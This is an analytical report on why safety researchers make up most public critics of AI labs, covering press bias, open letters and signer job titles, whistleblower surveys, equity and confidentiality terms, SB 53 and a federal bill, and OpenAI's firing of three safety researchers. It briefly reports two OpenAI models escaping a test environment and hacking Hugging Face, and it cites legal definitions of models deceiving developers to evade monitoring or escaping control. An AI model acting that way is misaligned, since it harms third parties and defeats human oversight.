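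The ratio also depends on how each person is classified. Hitzig has said her work at OpenAI included early safety policies, and counting her as safety staff would raise the ratio under the low guess from 7.3 to 8.2.

Anthropic has 5,300 employees but only four speakers, too few for a useful estimate. Three of the four worked on safety. Safety staff would therefore be overrepresented by a ratio of 7.5 if they made up 10 percent of the company, and 2.5 if they made up 30 percent. The second figure may be closer, since Anthropic has long presented itself as the lab most concerned with safety. If Coxon, the fourth speaker, should also be counted as safety staff, the ratios rise to 10 and 3.3.

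### How the press affects the list

Most of the people on the list became known through journalists, who don't choose their subjects at random. Platformer's writer admitted to being "naturally sympathetic" to insiders who warn about problems that haven't happened yet, because journalism often serves the same purpose. This sympathy makes coverage more likely but doesn't guarantee that it will be flattering, as the same article called the AI safety argument "a bit tedious".

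A difference in press coverage could explain much of the ratio. If journalists noticed 80 percent of the safety staff who criticize OpenAI by name and only 20 percent of the other critics, the 8 safety speakers on the list would represent 10 real ones, and the 3 others would represent 15. Safety staff would make up 40 percent of all the speakers instead of 73 percent. Their ratio would fall from 7.3 to 4 under the low guess and from 2.4 to about 1.3 under the high one. Nobody has measured the difference in coverage. It might explain nearly all of the over-representation under the broadest definition, but it would have to be extreme to explain the narrow estimate.

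KSAT says Coxon was a "little-known engineer" before his posts, which had more than 115 million views within days. According to Gold and colleagues, his thread gained attention after Hubinger, a more senior colleague who worked on safety, wrote that he was right. If Hubinger had said nothing, few people might have read Coxon's alarming posts. Other engineers may already have written similar posts without a well-known safety researcher to vouch for them.

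Quiet departures get little attention. Harsh Mehta, who worked in research and development, and the AI scientist Behnam Neyshabur left Anthropic around the same time as Sharma. PC Gamer lists them in one sentence of an article about Sharma, and VKTR reports that both said they were leaving to "start something new". They criticized nobody, so journalists had little to write about, and there is no way to tell whether they were satisfied with Anthropic or kept complaints to themselves.

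VKTR also mentions Dylan Scandinaro, a safety researcher who left Anthropic to become OpenAI's head of preparedness. He wrote that AI carried risks of "extreme and even irrecoverable harm" when explaining why he wanted the new job. Safety researchers who warn of catastrophe when they leave a lab are therefore not always protesting.

Officials may reinforce the pattern by inviting witnesses who are already well known. *NYC Council hearing to put AI risks in the spotlight* (Chen, 2026) lists Coxon, Turner and Kokotajlo as "high-profile whistleblowers" scheduled for the October hearing. Two of the three had worked on safety or governance. The council's speaker, Julie Menin, also invited other current and former employees to come forward, on the record or confidentially.

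Safety and policy staff also spoke for the companies. Anthropic sent the head of its Frontier Red Team, which tests models for dangerous abilities, and OpenAI, Meta and Google sent people who work on policy. When Menin asked them to quantify the risk of catastrophe, OpenAI's Morgan Dwyer said that she didn't know and that even a 1 percent chance would be unacceptable, according to Dugan's *NYC Lawmakers Grill AI Executives and Former Employees as City Weighs Guardrails*. Many safety and policy staff explain AI risk to outsiders as part of their jobs, so they already have practice and contacts that a hardware engineer would have to acquire before criticizing a lab in public.

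Press reports can also be wrong about what a speaker said. Nolan quotes Hubinger as writing that he put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade at "greater than 10 percent". Gold and colleagues reported the same estimate as under 10 percent, and Financial Express attributed a warning of more than 10 percent to Anthropic itself. The direct quotation is the most reliable. A similar error about a speaker's job title could put them in the wrong group, and with 11 speakers at OpenAI, one such error would change the safety share by 9 percentage points.

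The definition of an employee also excludes contractors, who do much of the data labeling and review of disturbing content and often formally work for other companies. Their public complaints tend to be about pay and working conditions. Including them would add many people to the workforce and probably some speakers, few of whom would be safety staff or would be warning about superintelligence.

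## Open letters and anonymous surveys at AI labs

The 19 named critics of the AI labs mostly spoke alone or in small groups, but many more lab employees have signed open letters. Signing takes a few minutes and exposes each person less, so the letters can show whether employees who don't speak out alone have similar worries.

### What "Pacing the Frontier" asked for

The largest letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), appeared on July 28. Its signers warned that AI companies might soon automate AI research, which could speed up progress until nobody understood or controlled the resulting systems. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to "pace" that progress, but didn't ask anyone to slow down yet. The policy advocate Peter Wildeford said of the signers he had talked to, "They don't want a pause" (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across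 Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*).

Employees circulated the petition before it was published, according to Metz and Ghaffary's *More than 1,100 workers of AI firms calls on US govt*. Two nonprofits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, supported it, according to Reuters' *Tech employees call for US-backed global effort to manage risks*. A week earlier, OpenAI had disclosed that two of its models had escaped a test environment and hacked another company, Hugging Face.

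The letter is a poor example of dissent because employees of Anthropic and OpenAI who signed it were publicly agreeing with their companies. Both companies endorsed the letter, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist signed it. Gold (2026) reported in *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that week that the industry might have to pace AI development. Meta declined to comment, and Google said only that it was committed to developing AI safely.

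The letter's wording also made it easy to sign. The blogger thezvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, points out that the letter separates preparing to slow down from slowing down, avoids the word "pause" and doesn't spell out the worst dangers. This meant that people who disagree about how dangerous AI is could all sign. One signer was Joshua Achiam of OpenAI, who in 2024 had said that the "Right to Warn" signers were making the company less safe. He added a comment saying he hoped the new tools would not be "expansive or excessive".

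These features make the letter a fairly good test of who will put their name to a concern when the risk is low.

### Why signing is easier than speaking alone

In the volunteer's dilemma, one report is enough, so each additional witness gives the others a reason to wait. But a petition's influence comes from the number of names, so one employee's signature doesn't make another's unnecessary. Each signature also makes it safer for others to sign.

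Suppose a lab would punish at most five of the people who signed a letter by name, chosen at random, and each person punished would lose 100 units. A lone signer would be certain to lose 100. With 500 named signers, the chance of punishment is 1 percent and the expected loss is 1. An engineer who values having spoken at 2 units would sign with 499 others but not alone, although her concern is the same in both cases.

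Someone still has to sign first, but organizers can reduce this problem by collecting signatures privately and publishing them all at once, or by recruiting famous people whom the company is unlikely to punish. The first 20 names on the July letter include a chief executive, several company founders and four chief scientists or chief science officers. According to thezvi, the organizers seem to have concentrated on senior people. The list therefore can't show whether senior staff are naturally more willing to sign.

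Several signers said they wanted their colleagues to know where they stood. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI who now works at Thinking Machines, wrote that the statement "helps establish common knowledge" about the possible need for coordination. A worried engineer may suspect that her colleagues are worried too, but a public list lets them all see who shares the concern and know that the others can see it. This helps people who had kept quiet because they thought they were the only ones.

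### What jobs the signers have

*Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026), a plain-text copy of the list from launch day, has 1,134 entries, 867 named and 267 anonymous. A later version on the letter's site has 1,171 entries and begins with the same 20 people in the same order. The total had reached 1,324 by early August, according to the programmer Simon Willison.

The table sorts the 867 named signers by the titles they gave. The numbers come from a hand count, so they are approximate.

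| Stated title | Named signers | Share of informative titles |
|---|---|---|
| None | 380 | |
| Only "Member of Technical Staff" | 230 | |
| Safety, alignment or evaluations | 43 | 17% |
| General software engineering | 36 | 14% |
| Infrastructure, hardware, networks or production | 17 | 7% |
| Product, design or deployment | 16 | 6% |
| Sales | 9 | 4% |
| Recruiting | 3 | 1% |
| Everything else, largely research | 133 | 52% |

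About 70 percent of the named signers gave no title or only "Member of Technical Staff", which OpenAI and Anthropic use for both researchers and engineers. The count for each type of work is therefore a minimum. For example, Nicholas Joseph signed as a "Member of Technical Staff" and mentioned only in his comment that he leads pretraining at Anthropic. Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September, signed without a title.

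Some safety staff also left out their specialty. Five of the signers are safety staff on the list of named critics: Jan Leike, Neel Nanda, Evan Hubinger, Samuel Marks and David Robinson, who had not yet resigned from OpenAI. Only Hubinger and Robinson gave titles that showed they worked on safety. If all safety staff left out their specialty as often as these five, the 43 in the table would represent about 108 people, or 12 percent of the named signers. This estimate is shaky because it rests on five well-known people, who may have felt no need to explain who they were.

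Infrastructure staff signed the letter, including Anthropic's infrastructure lead, OpenAI's pretraining systems lead, two production engineers and a network engineer at Meta, and an engineer working on training infrastructure at Thinking Machines. The list of named critics had no clear example of infrastructure staff, but the letter shows that some will sign a public statement about AI risk, at least when their employer doesn't object.

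Google's part of the list is the most informative because 93 of its 124 named signers gave a title that describes their work. Of these, 27 are software engineers, who therefore make up at least 22 percent of Google's named signers, and six have titles that mention safety, alignment or oversight. Of the 43 Meta signers who gave informative titles, 13 work on safety or evaluations and another 13 on software or infrastructure. This difference could come from the companies' workforces or from whom the organizers happened to know.

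Safety staff make up 17 percent of the signers with informative titles, compared with 14 of the 19 named critics (74 percent). If they are 10 percent of the labs' workforce, their representation ratio among these signers is about 1.7, and if they are 30 percent, it is about 0.6. The same assumptions gave ratios of 7.3 and 2.4 for OpenAI's public critics. The missing titles make all of these ratios rough, but the difference between signers and critics is large.

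The list also can't show what share of engineers signed. Andrew Trask compared the signatures with the number of employees on LinkedIn and got 9.8 percent for Anthropic, 3.3 percent for OpenAI and 1.9 percent for Google, in results reproduced by thezvi. The Google figure is probably too high, because its signers come from the whole company, while the total he used appears to cover only Google DeepMind. Most employees did not sign, and nobody knows how many of them had seen the letter, disagreed with it or preferred to stay out of it.

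### Who stayed anonymous and who said more

| Company | Signers | Anonymous | Left a comment | Company's response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 533 | 128 (24%) | 22 (4%) | Endorsed the letter |
| OpenAI | 330 | 58 (18%) | 15 (5%) | Endorsed the letter |
| Google | 191 | 67 (35%) | 16 (8%) | General statement about safety |
| Meta | 62 | 11 (18%) | 14 (23%) | Declined to comment |

Google's signers were about twice as likely as OpenAI's to stay anonymous, as one would expect if employees feel safer when their company has endorsed a letter. Meta and Anthropic fit this explanation less well. Meta's anonymous share was as low as OpenAI's, although it had only 62 signers. At Anthropic, almost a quarter of signers withheld their names from a letter that their chief executive had signed. They can hardly have feared punishment for agreeing with him, but they may have wanted to avoid journalists,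 online abuse or the disapproval of a future employer.

Only 70 of the 1,134 signers left a comment, which takes more effort than a signature and commits the writer to a particular view. Those who commented were more willing to be identified. Five of them (7 percent) were anonymous, compared with 24 percent of all signers.

The comments provide little evidence that engineers who sign are less willing than other signers to explain themselves. Eight of the 65 named commenters (12 percent) have safety titles, compared with 43 of the 867 named signers (5 percent), but this is partly because commenters gave informative titles more often (about 35 of the 65, compared with 30 percent of named signers). Among people with informative titles, safety staff are 23 percent of commenters and 17 percent of signers. With only eight safety staff among the commenters, chance could easily explain that difference.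 Seven commenters, or 20 percent of those with informative titles, work in software, infrastructure or deployment, which is close to their share of the signers.

The clearest difference is between companies. Nearly a quarter of Meta's signers left a comment, compared with about 4 percent at Anthropic and OpenAI. Many people with mild views will probably sign a letter if their chief executive signs it and their company praises it. The few who signed at Meta, which said nothing about the letter, may have cared more.

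Some engineers went well beyond the cautious text. David Clyde, who works on pretraining at OpenAI, said he was "quite afraid" of every path he could see without a negotiated slowdown in the near future. Jon Wolverton, a senior software engineer at Google, wrote that competition constrains all the labs "to minimize their work on catastrophic risks". Others had much milder views. A network engineer at Meta, for example, asked people to take every outcome seriously whether they felt optimistic or pessimistic.

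Only one commenter, Swante Scholz of Google, directly criticized his own employer. He worried that "my company is contributing to AI race dynamics" that make a catastrophe more likely. But the list of 19 critics also includes people who criticized the industry's conduct, so at least four commenters belong on it: Scholz, Wolverton, and two Anthropic employees, one in operations and one on the technical staff. None of the four gave a safety title, so adding them would lower the share of named critics who worked on safety from 74 to 61 percent, or to 70 percent if the two whose jobs are unclear did safety work. Few journalists would have noticed the four commenters' views if they had posted them alone.

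Some opponents of AI regulation suspected that the signers wanted to hype their products or help their companies shape the rules. Robert O'Callahan, a senior staff software engineer at Google who signed by name, rejects this in *Thoughts on 'Pacing The Frontier'* (2026). He says that he signed because he agrees with the statement and that he believes every signer he knows is sincere. He can't speak for the hundreds he doesn't know. Self-interest is a more plausible motive for executives than for a software engineer at a company that didn't endorse the letter, although any employee with shares could gain if the rules favored large labs.

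### A letter about military use

Employees who signed "We Will Not Be Divided" in February 2026 had more to fear, because they were opposing their own government and possibly asking their employers to give up a valuable contract. Anthropic had refused to let the Pentagon use its models for mass surveillance of Americans or for weapons that kill without human oversight, and the letter called on the leaders of Google and OpenAI to refuse as well. Both companies were in talks to accept the arrangement Anthropic had rejected, according to TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter urging limits*.

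The signers accuse the Pentagon of trying to divide the companies by making each fear that the other would give in. They explain why a joint letter might help: "That strategy only works if none of us know where the others stand." Axios' *Google, OpenAI workers push for military AI limits* (2026) reports that the organizers said they had no ties to any AI company or political group.

The letter gained signers quickly. The Decoder reported 175 from Google and nearly 50 from OpenAI. A marketing blog post, *Open Letter from Google and OpenAI Employees Raises Concerns* (2026), lists 573 from Google and 93 from OpenAI on February 28. By March 10 the total was nearly 900, according to Fortune (2026).

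Engadget's *Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter in ‘solidarity’ with Anthropic* reports that about half the signers had withheld their names when the letter had just over 450 signatures. The table compares this with the two other letters.

| Letter | Whose position it challenged | Signers | Anonymous |
|---|---|---|---|
| "A Right to Warn", June 2024 | The signers' current or former employers | 13 | 46% |
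| "We Will Not Be Divided", February 2026 | The Pentagon, and possibly the employers | Over 450 | About 50% |
| "Pacing the Frontier", July 2026 | Neither of the two largest employers | 1,134 | 24% |

Anonymity was about twice as common in the two letters that challenged someone powerful, but the letters differ in many other ways, and three are too few to establish a rule. Google employees signed both of the 2026 letters in large numbers, so their rates of anonymity can be compared. Almost 400 of the 450 February signers in Engadget's count came from Google, and at least about 43 percent of them must have been anonymous, even if every OpenAI signer was too. In July, at most 35 percent of Google's signers were anonymous. Those who signed in February probably saw a greater risk than those who signed in July.

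The February letter shows that hundreds of employees would object to military use, as thousands at Google had done over Project Maven. Nobody appears to have published a count of the signers by job, so the number of engineers among them is unclear.

More than 100 Google employees working on AI also wrote to the company's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, to demand the same limits, according to The Decoder. Because that letter went to a superior, it was employee voice until the press reported it. Some Google and OpenAI employees later signed a legal filing in support of Anthropic, acting in a personal capacity.

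### Surveys that promise anonymity

An open letter records only the people who agree with it. A survey could also count employees who have concerns but never sign anything, and could compare engineers with safety staff directly. No published survey has yet done this for the AI labs.

The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI) has invited employees of Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft AI, xAI, Anthropic and Meta to take an anonymous survey. The questions cover whether employees know of concerns to raise, what stops people from speaking up, how companies evaluate concerns and which channels exist. The core questions take about 5 minutes and the optional ones about 10. Coventry University's ethics board approved the survey, and AIWI promises to publish a report, but no results seem to have appeared yet.

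Anonymous respondents are hard to verify. For its survey, AIWI reaches people through selected channels, asks trivia that only insiders would know, and checks for inconsistent answers. Every question is optional, including the one about the respondent's employer. AIWI promises "no metadata collection" on the survey page, but also says there that it will monitor metadata on how people complete the survey. This may be harmless, such as recording how long a person takes, but it could reasonably make a worried employee hesitate.

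The report may not settle whether engineers are less concerned. AIWI's list of topics doesn't include the respondent's job, although the questionnaire may ask about it. People who answer a survey by a whistleblowing charity are also more likely than their colleagues to have concerns, and those who are most afraid may not answer. If safety staff hear about AIWI more often than engineers do, they would be over-represented among its respondents.

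An earlier survey has similar gaps. *Whistleblower protections for AI employees* (Wilson, Gibson and colleagues, 2025) reported that AI employees either didn't know where to report concerns or feared retaliation for reporting them. It relied on an anonymous survey by the nonprofit OAISIS/Third Opinion, whose results had not yet been published. The report gives three quotations but no sample size, response rate or list of respondents' jobs. The quotations may not be typical, because the report argues for a law to protect AI whistleblowers and one of its five authors, Karl Koch, founded AIWI.

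The quotations still give examples of how insiders reason. One employee expected "subtle, indirect consequences rather than overt retaliation like termination" for using official channels. This resembles the fear of being seen as a troublemaker that Milliken, Morrison and Hewlin found in their interviews. Another employee thought that telling a journalist anonymously might work best for an urgent concern, but would have preferred a more direct channel.

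More insiders may now be speaking to journalists anonymously. In a separate post, AIWI says that such disclosures have far outpaced public ones over the past year. It relied on cases it had found itself, so the size of the shift is uncertain. If AIWI is right, a list of named critics misses most of the people who take concerns outside their company, and it is hard to tell how many of the missing people are engineers.

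### Whether engineers share the concern

Many engineers at AI labs evidently share at least a mild version of the concern. The July signers with informative job titles included 53 software and infrastructure engineers and 43 safety staff. Of the 15 named critics with similar concerns, all but Coxon worked on safety or policy. Signers without informative titles can't explain a difference that large, because even with only 53 engineers, a 14 to 1 ratio would require about 740 safety staff among the 867 signers who gave their names.

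Safety staff and engineers signed in similar numbers, but the labs probably employ far more engineers, so safety staff are probably still more likely to sign. Differences in concern could therefore explain part of the gap between the two groups among public critics.

The letters also don't show that engineers agree with the critics about everything. A person can want the government to prepare for a slowdown without sharing Coxon's belief that the labs are acting recklessly. Some people may even have signed a statement with little thought because a chief executive agreed with it.

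The most likely explanation is that some engineers have serious concerns but won't voice them alone. Clyde and Wolverton described theirs in public when a thousand colleagues were signing the same page. A survey of a random sample of one lab's staff could test this by asking people what their jobs are, how worried they are and whom they have told.

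## Contracts, equity and legal protection at AI labs

An engineer takes little risk when she signs a letter that her chief executive has also signed. If she publishes the same worry alone, her risk depends on what she has promised her employer, how much of her wealth is in its shares, whether she needs the job to stay in the country, and whether the law protects her. Some of these risks are much the same for everyone at a lab, while others depend on the job.

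### What OpenAI's departing staff had to sign

Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to promise never to disparage the company. Those who refused risked losing *vested* equity, meaning shares or similar stakes they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo put nearly $2 million at risk by refusing to sign, according to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026).

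After journalists reported its exit terms, OpenAI said it would not take back anyone's vested equity. It also dropped the promise not to disparage the company from its standard exit papers, and released former employees from that promise unless the company had made the same one to them.

Confidentiality agreements remained in place after OpenAI backed down on non-disparagement agreements. A non-disparagement agreement forbids criticism, even if it relies only on public facts, while a confidentiality agreement forbids revealing company information, whether or not it is critical. The "Right to Warn" letter came out after OpenAI's change, and its signers still complained that confidentiality agreements "block us from voicing our concerns".

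These agreements probably restrict engineers more than safety researchers, although nobody has compared the two. Safety researchers publish some of their work, so they can base a warning on papers that anyone can read. Much of what an infrastructure engineer knows about a training system is a trade secret, so a specific warning from her is more likely to break her agreement. A general warning like Jacob Coxon's reveals no secrets, but a company can dismiss it more easily.

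### Shares and visas

In the earlier inequality, $L$ was what an employee's equity would lose if her warning succeeded. OpenAI's old terms added a loss that did not depend on success. If $F$ is the equity an employee expects to lose by refusing to sign, she speaks only if

$$p(B - L) > qC + F$$

For someone with $2 million in vested equity who thought she had a one-in-four chance of losing it, $F$ would have been $500,000, even if nobody paid attention to her warning. OpenAI's reversal brought $F$ close to zero for vested equity but left $L$ unchanged.

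Equity can keep people quiet in two other ways. Employees who resign or lose their jobs usually forfeit their unvested equity, as Coxon did. Shares in a private company are hard to sell without its cooperation, so a former employee with unsold shares may depend on the company for years.

No lab publishes how much equity its safety staff and engineers hold. The amount probably depends more on rank and starting date than on the type of work, because early employees got their shares when the companies were worth far less. An engineer or safety researcher who joined in 2021 could have much more to lose than a member of the other group who joined in 2025. Equity is therefore a good explanation for why employees in general stay silent, but it does little to explain the difference between the two groups.

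Immigration status raises the same problem. *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues, 2026) calls it a "powerful deterrent" for employees who depend on a visa. There are no figures on visas by role at the labs. If safety staff and engineers hold them at similar rates, depending on a visa probably deters safety staff more, because more employers could sponsor an engineer.

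### Where a critic could work next

Safety researchers move between labs, government institutes and independent research groups. Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, whom OpenAI fired in October 2026, are typical. Before joining OpenAI, Korbak worked at Anthropic, Wang led a team at the UK's AI Security Institute, and Balesni helped found Apollo Research, which studies AI misalignment. They describe these careers in their open letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*. Rival labs also hire safety staff who leave. John Schulman and Jan Leike both moved from OpenAI to Anthropic in 2024, and Ilya Sutskever founded his own company, according to Fortune (2024).

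Technical staff outside safety are in great demand too. Fortune (2026) reported in January that several people had left Thinking Machines, a start-up that had raised about $2 billion the previous July, and that at least one researcher was going to OpenAI. Those who left were founders and researchers rather than ordinary engineers, and the reports don't present them as public critics. Their moves show that labs compete for talent, but not that a lab would hire an engineer who had just publicly called the industry reckless.

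Suppose an infrastructure engineer has 100 potential employers, five of which would hire a public critic, and a safety researcher has 20, eight of which would. The engineer has five times as many options as the researcher if both leave quietly, but fewer if both speak out first. Speaking out would eliminate 95 percent of the engineer's options and 60 percent of the researcher's.

The numbers are invented, and the conclusion depends on them. A bank or a carmaker that needs someone to run its computers may not care what she once wrote about superintelligence. If 50 of her 100 potential employers did not care, she would still have far more choice than the safety researcher. She would probably earn less than at a lab, though, and would have to give up work on the most advanced systems.

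Safety researchers' job options outside the labs are also less secure than they look. Independent groups need access to the labs' models and staff, so a group that tests a lab's models might hesitate to hire someone the lab has accused of leaking, even if it admires her. Criticizing a lab's strategy would put her job prospects at less risk than revealing its secrets.

### Whom California protects

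California passed the first of these laws written for frontier AI, meaning the most powerful models. The governor approved the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), usually called SB 53, in September 2025. State law already protected employees who reported legal violations to a government agency or to someone with authority inside the company. SB 53 added protection for warnings about catastrophic risks that involve no legal violation, but only when the warning comes from a "covered employee".

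California Legislature's *Labor Code section 1107* defines this as "an employee responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". The definition therefore depends on a person's responsibilities, not on what she has seen. Four kinds of event count as a critical safety incident:

- someone steals, alters or gains unauthorized access to a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, and this causes injury or property damage
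- a catastrophic risk causes actual harm
- a developer loses control of a model and someone dies or is injured
- outside a test designed to provoke it, a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that clearly increases catastrophic risk

SB 53's whistleblower protections clearly cover a member of a team that tests models for dangerous abilities. It is uncertain whether they cover engineers. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, an analysis by a legal research institute, points out that a broad reading could include anyone who works on information security, because they help to prevent the theft of model weights. A narrow reading could exclude even some of the safety team. The courts may have to decide how broadly the law applies.

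On the broad reading, an infrastructure engineer who controls access to the model weights has a good claim to protection. An engineer who schedules jobs on a cluster has a weaker claim, and a product engineer who designs a chat window has almost none. Each would have to guess how a judge might classify her job before deciding whether to report.

The risk must also threaten death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The model must contribute by giving expert help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, by carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by escaping control.

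Engineers outside the definition are still covered by the general law, and SB 53 expanded the violations they can report under it by giving companies new duties. For example, a product engineer can report that a large developer has lied about its management of catastrophic risk, ignored its own published safety framework, or failed to report a critical incident within 15 days. The table shows how the two laws apply to some possible reports.

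| Report to a government authority | Safety researcher | Infrastructure or product engineer |
|---|---|---|
| The company ignored its own safety framework | Protected | Protected |
| Training a model broke copyright law | Protected | Protected |
| A model could help someone kill 1,000 people with a virus, but no law has been broken | Protected | Only if the engineer counts as a covered employee |
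| A model could kill 20 people, but no law has been broken | Not protected | Not protected |
| Advertising in a chatbot is lawful but manipulative | Not protected | Not protected |

Both laws protect reports to authorities or inside the company. Neither lists newspapers or social media as recipients, so neither would have protected the critics' public statements as such.

Under SB 53, a worried engineer has a reason to go to a colleague on the safety team, who has clearer protection for reporting the danger. LawAI sees an advantage in limiting the law to people well placed to judge the risk. But the law may also reinforce the existing pattern at the labs, in which engineers leave speaking out to safety staff. SB 53 can't explain most of the OpenAI cases, because those critics spoke before it took effect.

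Contractors get no protection under either law, although labs often use them to test models for dangerous behavior. LawAI suggests that someone who works full-time for one lab on a long contract might persuade a court to treat her as an employee.

SB 53 also sets a legal minimum for whistleblowing policies at large developers, which it defines by annual revenue of more than $500 million and by how much computing power they have used to train a model. In January 2026, LawAI counted OpenAI as the only company publicly known to meet that definition. A large developer must let covered employees report anonymously inside the company. It must send monthly updates to the person who made the report and quarterly updates to its board. LawAI thinks that other employees can most likely use the channel too, but only to report violations of the law.

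An employee needs only "good faith" to use the channel, but she is protected from retaliation only if she has "reasonable cause" for her belief. If her identity leaks, she could have followed the procedure correctly and still have no retaliation claim.

A company that punishes a protected employee faces a state fine of up to $10,000, which a business with $500 million in annual revenue takes in about every ten minutes. Lawsuits are a stronger deterrent, because an employee can seek damages and a court order, and the burden of proof can shift to the employer.

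### The federal bill and the EU rules

The proposed federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act would cover current and former employees and independent contractors, whatever their role. An engineer who warned of a "substantial and specific danger" to public safety would have the same protection as a safety researcher. The act would also cover reports of security weaknesses that could let foreign entities steal AI technology, according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026). Infrastructure engineers are probably better placed than safety researchers to notice such weaknesses.

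Even so, the bill might favor safety staff in practice. It protects a warning about danger only if the company has failed "to appropriately respond". Gitau and colleagues object that nobody knows what this means and that a company could cite any response, however superficial, as a defense. The condition would also be harder for an engineer to meet than for safety staff, since she may notice a danger without learning what the safety team did about it.

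Under the bill, an employer couldn't use a confidentiality agreement against someone who had made a protected disclosure. Senator Chuck Grassley's office, which is promoting the bill, says that such agreements discourage staff from taking concerns even to Congress. An employee who suffered retaliation could get her job back, with double back pay and other compensation. Gitau and colleagues warn that the compensation might not cover unvested equity. An employee on $300,000 a year who won her case after a year out of work would get $600,000 in double back pay, but she might have lost $1.5 million in unvested shares.

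This analysis comes from organizations that support the bill and want to add protection for immigration status, for staff of outside organizations that test the labs' models, and for going public when other channels have failed or the danger is imminent.

Grassley, a Republican, introduced the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (U.S. Congress, 2025) in May 2025 with two other Republicans and three Democrats. In late September 2026 he tried to pass it by unanimous consent, a fast procedure that a single senator can block. It was still pending in early November. Democrats then won majorities in both chambers, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Unless Congress passes the bill before new members take their seats in January, its sponsors will have to introduce it again.

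Another federal proposal could affect California's protections. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) describes a draft by Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan that would, for three years, override state laws on how companies build AI models. Trahan's office says it would replace state frontier safety laws with federal rules. It is unclear whether it would also replace SB 53's whistleblower sections, which are part of California's labor code. Obernolte also co-sponsors the whistleblower bill.

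The EU's 2019 whistleblower directive covers a wider range of people, including contractors, former staff and job applicants. It also protects relatives who could face retaliation at work. LawAI notes that SB 53 does not protect relatives, although couples in the San Francisco Bay Area often both work in AI. From August 2026, the directive is due to cover reports of violations of the EU's AI Act, under a provision of that act.

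| | California law | Federal bill | EU rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status in late 2026 | In force | Pending | Directive in force; AI extension due from August 2026 |
| Engineer reporting a danger that breaks no law | Only as a covered employee | Yes, if the company failed to respond appropriately | Generally no |
| Contractors | No | Yes | Yes |
| Outside evaluators | No | Not if they work for a separate organization | Depends on their link to the lab |
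| Statements to the public | No | No | In limited circumstances |

The EU rules come closest to protecting public dissent, but they cover breaches of EU law, so they would do little for an engineer who thinks a lawful race to superintelligence is reckless. They also do little for most AI lab employees, since the largest American labs do most of their development in California and Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, outside the EU.

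### The three dismissals at OpenAI

OpenAI dismissed Korbak, Wang and Balesni on October 1, 2026. Its investigation reportedly began after a press article about a new model design that made the model's reasoning harder for humans to see. The company suspected the three of passing details of its designs to Ryan Greenblatt, an outside safety researcher, partly through disappearing Signal messages. In September, its security team asked them to unlock their personal phones and then to show their Signal chats. These details come from the *Wall Street Journal*, as relayed in Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats*.

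In a statement on October 9, OpenAI said that the three researchers had broken clear policies on handling sensitive information, and that it had found a serious breach of trust "beyond what's outlined in the letter they published". It did not say publicly what the further breach was. It denied that the firings had anything to do with safety concerns, writing, "We have not and do not terminate any of our employees for raising concerns". Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’* quotes the statement at length.

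The three deny being the article's source and say it damaged their own efforts to get the labs to limit such designs. Korbak had been OpenAI's technical contact for METR, a nonprofit that investigated the Hugging Face hack. He said the company told him it was firing him over how he communicated with METR, according to Global News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). Balesni had been negotiating with other labs and believed he had senior executives' support. Wang had access to an executive's email for recruiting and says she accidentally opened a sensitive message and reported it within minutes.

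Both sides agree that the three dealt with outsiders, but they disagree about whether the rules allowed what they shared. Nobody outside the company can settle this without seeing the evidence. All three had also expressed alarm in public before OpenAI fired them. In *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, the blogger Zvi quotes a post in which Korbak said he was "quite unhappy with much of what OpenAI does" and very happy that he was allowed to say so. The timing is consistent with retaliation, but the three may also have broken the rules.

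Earlier, in April 2024, OpenAI fired Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov for alleged leaking, as Woo and Palazzolo reported in *OpenAI Researchers, Including Ally of Sutskever, Fired for Alleged Leaking*. Aschenbrenner worked on a safety team and Izmailov had spent time on one. Aschenbrenner disputed the allegation and said he had shared only a harmless brainstorming document with outside researchers. All five people in these two cases had a background in safety, but this doesn't prove that OpenAI treats safety staff more harshly, because the press may overlook engineers who lose their jobs over leaks.

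Safety researchers also risk revealing too much, or being accused of it, because their work involves consulting outside experts, helping independent evaluators and negotiating common standards with other labs. An infrastructure engineer rarely has a professional reason to message an evaluator such as METR. Even if a lab enforced its rules equally, safety staff would probably face more leak investigations. Their outside contacts also help them speak out, so these contacts can make them both more visible as critics and easier to fire.

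SB 53 and the federal bill would not normally protect employees who share information with METR or Greenblatt, because neither is a regulator.

Wang warned her former colleagues that anyone who raised concerns or worked closely with outside safety groups "could be next", according to Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter*. The effect on those colleagues depends less on who is right than on whether they know what contact with outsiders is allowed. Even if OpenAI fired the three for a serious breach that it can't describe publicly, careful researchers may still conclude that ordinary contact could get them fired. The three asked the company to publish clear rules on working with external safety organizations. OpenAI said it was finalizing contracts with outside assessors and would be "extremely forgiving" of mistakes made in good faith.

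So far, the dismissals have led to more public dissent from safety staff. Adding the three to the 19 named critics would raise the share who worked on safety or policy from 74 to 77 percent (17 of 22). Any chilling effect would appear later, mostly among people who stay silent.
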